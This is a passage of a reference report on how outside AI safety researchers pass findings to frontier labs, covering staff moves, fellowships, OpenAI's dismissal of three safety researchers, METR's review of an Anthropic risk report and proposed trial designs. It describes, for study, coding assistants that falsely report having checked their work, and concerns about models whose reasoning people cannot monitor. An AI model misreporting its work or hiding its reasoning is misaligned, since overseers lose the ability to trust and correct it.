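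By August 2026 Balesni was making the case from inside a lab, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. He and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that would prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, conversations that few outside safety researchers could have arranged.

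Balesni and Korbak brought their skills, their contacts and an argument, but it is hard to tell whether they changed OpenAI's practice. Some of the company's leaders had already put their names to the 2025 paper. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the ability to monitor models had long been a core part of its research. In September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The argument had clearly reached the top of the company, but no public evidence shows that it changed a design, so this looks like conceptual use.

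The invented university team from earlier in this reference could trace a method more easily. Suppose the lab hires the doctoral student who wrote most of the university team's 300 programming tasks. She knows which changes would spoil the test, and if she joins the lab's team that tests new models, she could have it running in a month. If the lab puts her on an unrelated product, the university team has lost its best programmer and the lab still doesn't use the test.

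Outside groups have reason to worry about such losses because the groups are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), while the leading labs employ thousands. If two people leave METR for a lab with 2,000 employees, METR loses more than 4 per cent of its staff and the lab grows by 0.1 per cent. Those who leave may also have the best contacts at the labs, since labs tend to recruit people they know.

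Whether a move is worth the loss depends on what the researcher was doing outside. Someone whose method needs a frontier model's activations may be able to finish the work only inside a lab. An evaluator who joins a lab can no longer judge it independently, and even the prospect of such a job can affect an evaluator's judgement. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare assessors who later work for companies they evaluated with regulators who join firms they once oversaw. They think this can erode scrutiny even without fraud.

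### Moves out of the labs

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of the company's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more effective and more comfortable arguing for safety from outside. She began alone on ARC Evals, a project at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The project became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

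People who leave a lab know how it develops models and what its managers will find convincing. This knowledge probably helped METR, though Barnes's experience alone doesn't explain its influence. In September 2023 Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with originating the broader framework that inspired the policy. Barnes had founded ARC Evals after working at OpenAI. But the group had also tested Anthropic's models, so direct contact between the two organisations may have mattered more than anything she had learned at OpenAI.

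METR still listed advising companies on their safety policies among its activities in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its best-known product is a chart of time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A New York Times caption in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls the chart an industry-wide obsession. The chart may affect how people at the labs think about the pace of progress, but their interest in it doesn't show that any lab trains or releases models differently.

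Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October 2024 because he expected his research to have more impact outside and wanted to be less biased, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. He then founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill that has since become law. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI's endorsement doesn't show that it got the bill passed, but former employees who work on legislation can help when research goes unused because a company doesn't want it, which brokers cannot change.

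Leaving a lab can be costly for someone who wants to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Former employees who keep shares have a financial reason to soften their criticism, and those with confidentiality agreements may have to leave out the most useful details.

Departures can also cut off outside researchers who relied on the person leaving. In December 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme to fund outside safety research. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, only three of the announcement's ten contributors, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still at the company by May 2024. OpenAI also closed the Superalignment team that month. Grant recipients might still have had their funding but not known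 anyone at OpenAI who was waiting for the results.

Changes within a company can have the same effect. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, in July 2024. His successor had stepped down by April 2025, and OpenAI then spread the work over several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. An outside group that relied on the head of that team would have needed a new contact twice in about nine months.

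Many people who leave a lab's safety staff go to another lab. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, the following February. Earlier departures from OpenAI's safety staff had led to the founding of Anthropic. If the semiconductor findings apply, a method that an outside group gets one lab to adopt may spread to another when staff change jobs, though the group would get no credit and might never hear of it.

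### Fellowships

Fellowships give newcomers a fixed period of supervised research. MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, and some of the mentors work at frontier labs. The Anthropic Fellows programme, announced in late 2024, pays people to do several months of safety research with mentors from Anthropic's staff.

By 2025 MATS was reporting that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni worked in AI safety. Anthropic reported that more than 40 per cent of its first group of fellows had joined the company full-time and over 80 per cent had produced papers.

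These figures measure recruitment and output, not whether any lab changed its practice because of a fellow's work. Both programmes select from many applicants, and some of the people they select would have found safety jobs or written papers anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show what the programmes add.

Fellows clearly gain skills and contacts. A mentor at a lab knows which problems trouble colleagues there and can suggest one that outsiders would not have thought of. Knowledge can also reach the lab, because the mentor has watched the work closely and can explain it to a training team.

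Fellows don't necessarily get access to the lab's own systems. Anthropic expected its first fellows to work mainly with open-weight models and public interfaces, so even a successful project could end with a method that no one had tried on an internal model. The mentor would then have to find an engineer willing to adapt it. A funder who wants labs to use the research could ask each mentor, six months after a project ends, whether anyone at the lab has tried the method and what happened.

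Fellowships can also recruit from too narrow a circle. Burt's argument against redundant contacts and Song and colleagues' finding about distant expertise both apply here. A programme that took a few people from accident investigation or financial auditing might bring labs methods they don't know about, although these fellows would need more teaching at the start.

### Visiting and part-time posts

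A visiting researcher joins a lab for a limited time and keeps a job elsewhere. Mądry, for example, was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he ran Preparedness. Visitors may bring knowledge of the lab's problems back to their universities and, as far as their contracts allow, can tell students which methods failed in practice. Like Allen's engineers who had worked abroad and come home, visitors may be most useful after they return.

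Outside groups can also bring someone in for a single project. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR, which later hired him. He brought skills METR needed and gained knowledge of the incident that few other outsiders had.

A professor on leave at a lab can lose as much independence as a new employee, especially if the lab pays in shares. The lab may worry that the visitor will take its secrets back to a university where many people consult for rivals. The visitor and the lab should agree in advance on what the visitor may share after returning. The agreement should cover failed attempts to use outside methods, because the methods' inventors would learn a lot from these failures and few people will publish them.

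### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had been in regular contact with outside researchers, some of it authorised by the company, and both linked their dismissal to that contact.

That summer Greenblatt drafted a proposal asking companies not to build models that would reason at length without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. In Gould and Fernandez's terms, Balesni was acting as a gatekeeper, bringing an outsider's idea to his own colleagues. After he and others at OpenAI wrote their own similar proposal, he acted as a representative by sharing a version of it with Greenblatt. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed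 company secrets first.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

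After The Information published its story about Astra on 1 September, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information.

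OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In its public statement, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but did not say what it was.

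The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, a reason he calls a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

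Wang's case differs because OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she needed the access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, which employers often keep private for legal reasons. The researchers' account fits what they say OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything the investigators found. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

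### Confidentiality as a limit on boundary spanning

Whoever is right, the case shows that some safety problems can be hard to discuss without coming close to revealing a trade secret. A new model's design helps determine whether people can read its reasoning, and it is also among the things a lab most wants to hide from competitors. Anthropic barred its staff from sharing model architectures even with METR. An employee who removes every secret from a warning about a new design may leave outsiders with too little information to judge whether the warning is justified.

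The employee also needs permission for the channel, not only the conversation. Balesni says he had approval to speak to Greenblatt and was careful about what he shared, but OpenAI had not approved Signal. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that an investigator could use to confirm that nothing improper was shared. Boundary spanners at a lab would be safer using a company-approved channel and keeping their messages, even if this makes the conversation less frank.

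Greenblatt's several roles made the contact harder to judge. He was advocating a proposal about model designs and was also METR's contractor on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, and messages about either would have gone to the same person. Close contacts help a boundary spanner, but in a leak inquiry they can look like evidence of a leak.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not, and in November it took on METR as one of four assessors. The effect on other employees may last longer. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Balesni said that some worried the company would search their phones. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI and were passing on what unnamed colleagues had told them, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the effect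 is plausible, because when a company won't explain its reasons for a dismissal, colleagues can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid all of them.

The researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and treats clear rules as an early test of whether it did.

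Such rules could list the subjects that staff may never discuss, name the approved channels, and allow everything else. Staff could then talk to outsiders without asking each time, which suits informal contact better than a list of approved conversations. For doubtful cases, the rules should name someone who must answer in writing within a few days. An employee who followed the advice could later show it to an investigator, and the company could cite a specific rule if it believed the employee had broken one.

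## Testing whether a liaison role changed a lab's practice

A liaison at a frontier lab can be busy all year without changing how the lab trains or tests a model. An assessor can test for such a change by following one research finding at a time through the lab. The assessor checks whether someone inside knows about the finding, whether a person with authority has considered it, whether the lab has changed its training, testing or deployment, whether the change has lasted, and whether the lab would have made it anyway. These five checks are the author's own, and nobody has tried them on a liaison role.

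### The five checks

| Check | Evidence that would count | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside knows the finding | A member of the relevant team describes it correctly without prompting | Anyone allowed to interview staff |
| A decision-maker considered it | A dated note or minute that gives a decision and a reason | Staff, and embedded evaluators with access to internal documents |
| Training, testing or deployment changed | Change records for code, training data or release rules; sometimes a system card or revised risk report | Staff and embedded evaluators; outsiders see what the lab publishes |
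| The change lasted | Logs from six and twelve months later that show the test running and people acting on the results | Staff and embedded evaluators; outsiders can compare successive system cards |
| It would not have happened anyway | Plans from before the liaison raised the finding, and the fate of similar findings that nobody raised | Mostly staff |

The assessor should start by listing everything the liaison offered, including findings the lab never used. If most findings stop at the first check, the liaison needs more contact with the teams. If most stop at the second, the liaison probably lacks a sponsor with authority. Findings that a manager approves but nobody installs usually need a programmer.

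Someone other than the liaison should judge whether the role changed the lab's practice, because the liaison's contract may depend on the answer. That person should also work backwards from five recent changes to the lab's safety testing, asking the engineers where each idea came from. Some ideas will have come from a new hire or a conference, and a trace that starts with the liaison's own list would miss them.

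Outsiders can see very little of the second check, because labs publish the tests they run but have little reason to publish the ones they considered and rejected.

### How symbolic use passes for uptake

A lab that has already decided to release a model may still run an outside test and put the score in the system card. This is symbolic use, but the entry looks the same as one from a lab that had been ready to delay the release over a bad score. The assessor should therefore ask, before the test runs, which result would change the decision and who would make that decision. Afterwards, the best evidence is a case where the lab acted on an unwelcome result.

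A lab can also publish a threshold and then not treat crossing it as decisive. Anthropic had set 0.6 on an internal set of AI research tasks as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives a score of 0.613 for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. Anthropic still concluded, from other evidence, that the model did not reach that level. It disclosed the score, and the threshold rested on one designer's judgement, so the conclusion may well have been right.

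In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that labs will change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it even then, because commitments are meant to hold in such cases.

### A real trace: METR and Anthropic's staff survey

One of METR's criticisms of the February report is unusually well documented in public. METR was reviewing the report, not brokering research, but its criticism had to pass the same five checks.

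The section under review dealt with automated R&D, the risk that AI systems take over research and speed up technical progress faster than people can manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not yet do the jobs of Anthropic's researchers. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether better tools could, within three months, turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" thought this was more than 50 per cent likely, which was the threshold.

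METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this is much weaker evidence than it seems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. Five respondents had at first chosen a higher answer, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel pushed towards the reassuring answer in a conversation.

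Staff were also told in the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level. After running its own trials of AI's effect on programmers, METR doubted that people judge such effects well. Anthropic's respondents gave estimates of their productivity gain from the model that ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

METR had two objections to the argument itself. It said that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. It also said that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without justifying this.

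METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A lab could truthfully write that METR shared its conclusion and still mislead readers about what METR thought of the lab's evidence.

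The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team unpublished material and a Slack channel shared with Anthropic staff. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. In correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, saying the person "was clearly answering something different". The published "none" had therefore counted a missing answer as a no.

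METR delivered two reviews on 27 April and published them in May. The original covered the report as it stood. The updated one took account of two changes METR expected Anthropic to make, disclosing the missing answer and describing the tool improvements as "modest", as the survey question had. Given those changes, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue. It kept four significant issues and three minor ones, including the missing low-probability answer and the small sample.

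The criticism clearly passed the first check, since Anthropic's staff discussed it with METR for weeks. It partly passed the second. Someone who could speak for the report seems to have been willing to change its wording, but no public document names who weighed the larger criticisms or gives their reasons.

The evidence is weaker on the third check. METR's updated review records only an expectation that Anthropic would make the edits. For its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had a revised document from the company. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its safety policy, which runs to 26 May, does not mention a revised February risk report, though the log mainly tracks the policy itself. Even if Anthropic made both edits, they would have improved its description of the survey but not the survey itself.

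Anthropic's August risk report differed much more. According to thezvi, it included a new test built from research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic's newest internal model diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them, against the 85 per cent it would expect from a model able to replace its researchers. Anthropic also looked at robotics, biotechnology, energy and other fields, partly by interviewing specialists, although its estimate for robotics came from one person. METR had suggested experts' first-hand impressions as one way to support the claim about other fields. According to a Benzinga article on Webull, Anthropic judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It now rated the risk as "low", but was less confident than before because its tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

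These additions answer several of METR's complaints, but METR may not have caused them. Anthropic had written in February that its reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less sure of what its models could not do, and by August it had considerably more capable models. Its policy had a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress before METR's review began. Anthropic clarified that threshold on 2 April, a week after receiving METR's list, but credited unnamed "readers" with the suggestion. The small edits would be easiest to attribute to METR, because hardly anyone outside the company could have known that a respondent had not answered.

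The results of the fourth check are mixed. Anthropic (2025) called METR's first review of a risk report a pilot for a possible accountability process, and outside review has continued since. From 29 April 2026 Anthropic's policy also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of risk reports, but the Trust did not request one for the August report. In the spring Anthropic could still veto publication of METR's review, and METR hoped to reduce that veto to a right to redact. The October agreement made that change, but other evaluators had also been asking for it.

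Mowshowitz does not mention whether the staff survey behind the August report offered an answer well below 50 per cent, so the first step in finishing this trace would be to check. If it did, the next step would be to ask whoever rewrote the question why they changed it, which METR's staff at Anthropic are now in a position to do.

### How brokers judge their own work

Few brokers check their own influence this closely. Kristine Newman and colleagues interviewed eight Canadian brokers in health care and surveyed 56 others in 2014 and 2015 for *A mixed methods examination of knowledge brokers* (2020). Of those surveyed, 23 per cent never or rarely evaluated the impact of their brokering, another 23 per cent sometimes did, and half usually or always did.

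Most respondents thought the best sign of success was that people used research in their decisions, but they most often measured use of the materials they produced, such as through website visits and downloads. Some interviewees relied on looser signs. One said, half joking, that the only way to keep score was whether clients kept coming back. Another could see the result when the government released a policy. A third counted it as a failure when everything went back to how it had been once a study ended, which is close to the fourth check.

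Newman and colleagues recruited a small sample through brokers' networks and recommendations. People who agree to fill in a questionnaire about evaluation may also do more evaluation than their colleagues. A lab liaison could easily fall into the same habit by counting talks given and papers circulated.

### What a trial could randomise

A randomised trial would best answer the fifth check, but there are too few frontier labs to run one. With six labs, there are 20 ways to choose which three get a liaison. Even if every lab with a liaison adopted more findings than every lab without one, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur in 2 of the 20 choices if liaisons made no difference. That is a 10 per cent chance, so the trial could never meet the usual 5 per cent standard. A trial with eight labs could meet it, but only if every lab with a liaison adopted more findings than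 every lab without one. Labs also hire each other's staff, so a liaison at one might influence the rest.

Within a single lab, outside experts could list findings, and researchers could randomly choose which ones the liaison takes up. Staff could still come across the others in the published literature. The trial should exclude urgent findings, because nobody should leave a serious fault unreported to preserve a comparison group. The liaison may draw attention away from the comparison findings, which would exaggerate the benefit.

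The lab could randomise which teams get a liaison, although teams in one company talk to each other. It could also give every team the liaison eventually, but in random order, which is easier to defend to the teams that have to wait. The comparison has to be between teams with and without the liaison in the same months, since a new model can change every team's priorities at once.

### How many findings a trial would need

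Suppose a lab adopts 10 per cent of suitable findings without a liaison, and a funder wants to detect a rise to 25 per cent. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody has published the rate at which labs adopt outside research. For a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power, the number of findings in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the adoption rate without a liaison and p₂ is the rate with one. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance. If p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.25, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 97 findings in each group and 194 in total.

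The field may well publish that many findings in a year, but most would not qualify, because a suitable finding needs reasonably good evidence, a team at the lab that could use it, and some change in practice that would count as adoption. A full-time liaison given 97 suitable findings in a year would have a little over two working days for each, whereas the physiotherapists who worked as brokers promoted four tools over six months. Several labs could pool their results over two or three years if they were willing to share records of the findings they had rejected.

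If the lab assigned whole teams to the liaison, the trial would need to be larger, because findings that go to the same team tend to succeed or fail together. With ten findings per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need about 184 findings in each group, or 19 teams with a liaison and 19 without.

A trial with 20 findings in each group could reliably detect only a rise in adoption from 10 per cent to about 46 per cent or more. If the liaison raised adoption to 25 per cent, the likely result would be five adoptions with the liaison and two without. A gap at least that large would occur about four times in ten even if the liaison had no effect.

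It would also help to measure an earlier step, the share of findings that get a written decision from a manager. If a liaison raised that share from 20 to 50 per cent, about 36 findings in each group would be enough to detect the change. A written decision is not uptake, since the manager may say no, but a finding without one has little chance of becoming part of the lab's routine.

A smaller comparison should pair findings with similar subjects, evidence and costs to the lab, and use a coin toss to assign one finding in each pair to the liaison. Only pairs in which the lab adopts one finding and not the other provide evidence about the liaison's effect. A significant result would need at least six such pairs, and with exactly six, the liaison's finding would have to be the one adopted in every pair. With 15 pairs and the adoption rates above, the lab would adopt only the liaison's finding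 in about three pairs and only the other finding in about one. That is too few to show that the role works, but the study could show where the liaison's findings stall compared with the others, and whether the liaison is having the dramatic effect that a lab might hope for.

### A one-page record

A liaison can make this easier by starting a page for each finding on the day they first raise it, before anyone knows whether the lab will adopt it. The entries below are invented and concern the university team's test for false reports by coding assistants.

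| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The finding and its source | Coding assistants sometimes say they have checked their work when the checking tool has failed; university team, 300 tasks |
| What the lab does now, and plans to do | No test for false reports and none planned, 3 March |
| What nobody may alter | The model gets no warning about faulty tools |
| Who knows about it | Two testing engineers described it correctly without prompting, 20 March |
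| Who decided, and why | Head of testing approved a trial, 14 April; a rise of 10 points between checkpoints means a review of the training data |
| What changed | Runs at every checkpoint from 2 June, cut to 60 tasks; link to the change record |
| When a result mattered | False reports rose from 9 to 21 per cent, 30 July; the team removed a batch of training data |
| Whether it lasted | Ran at 9 of the last 11 checkpoints, 2 December; its owner changed teams and a colleague took over |
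| Whether it would have happened anyway | The lab did not adopt the matched finding, which the liaison left alone |
| What the inventors know | They heard on 15 December that the lab uses the test; the rates stay confidential |
| Who verified this page | A colleague from another team, using the change records, 10 December |
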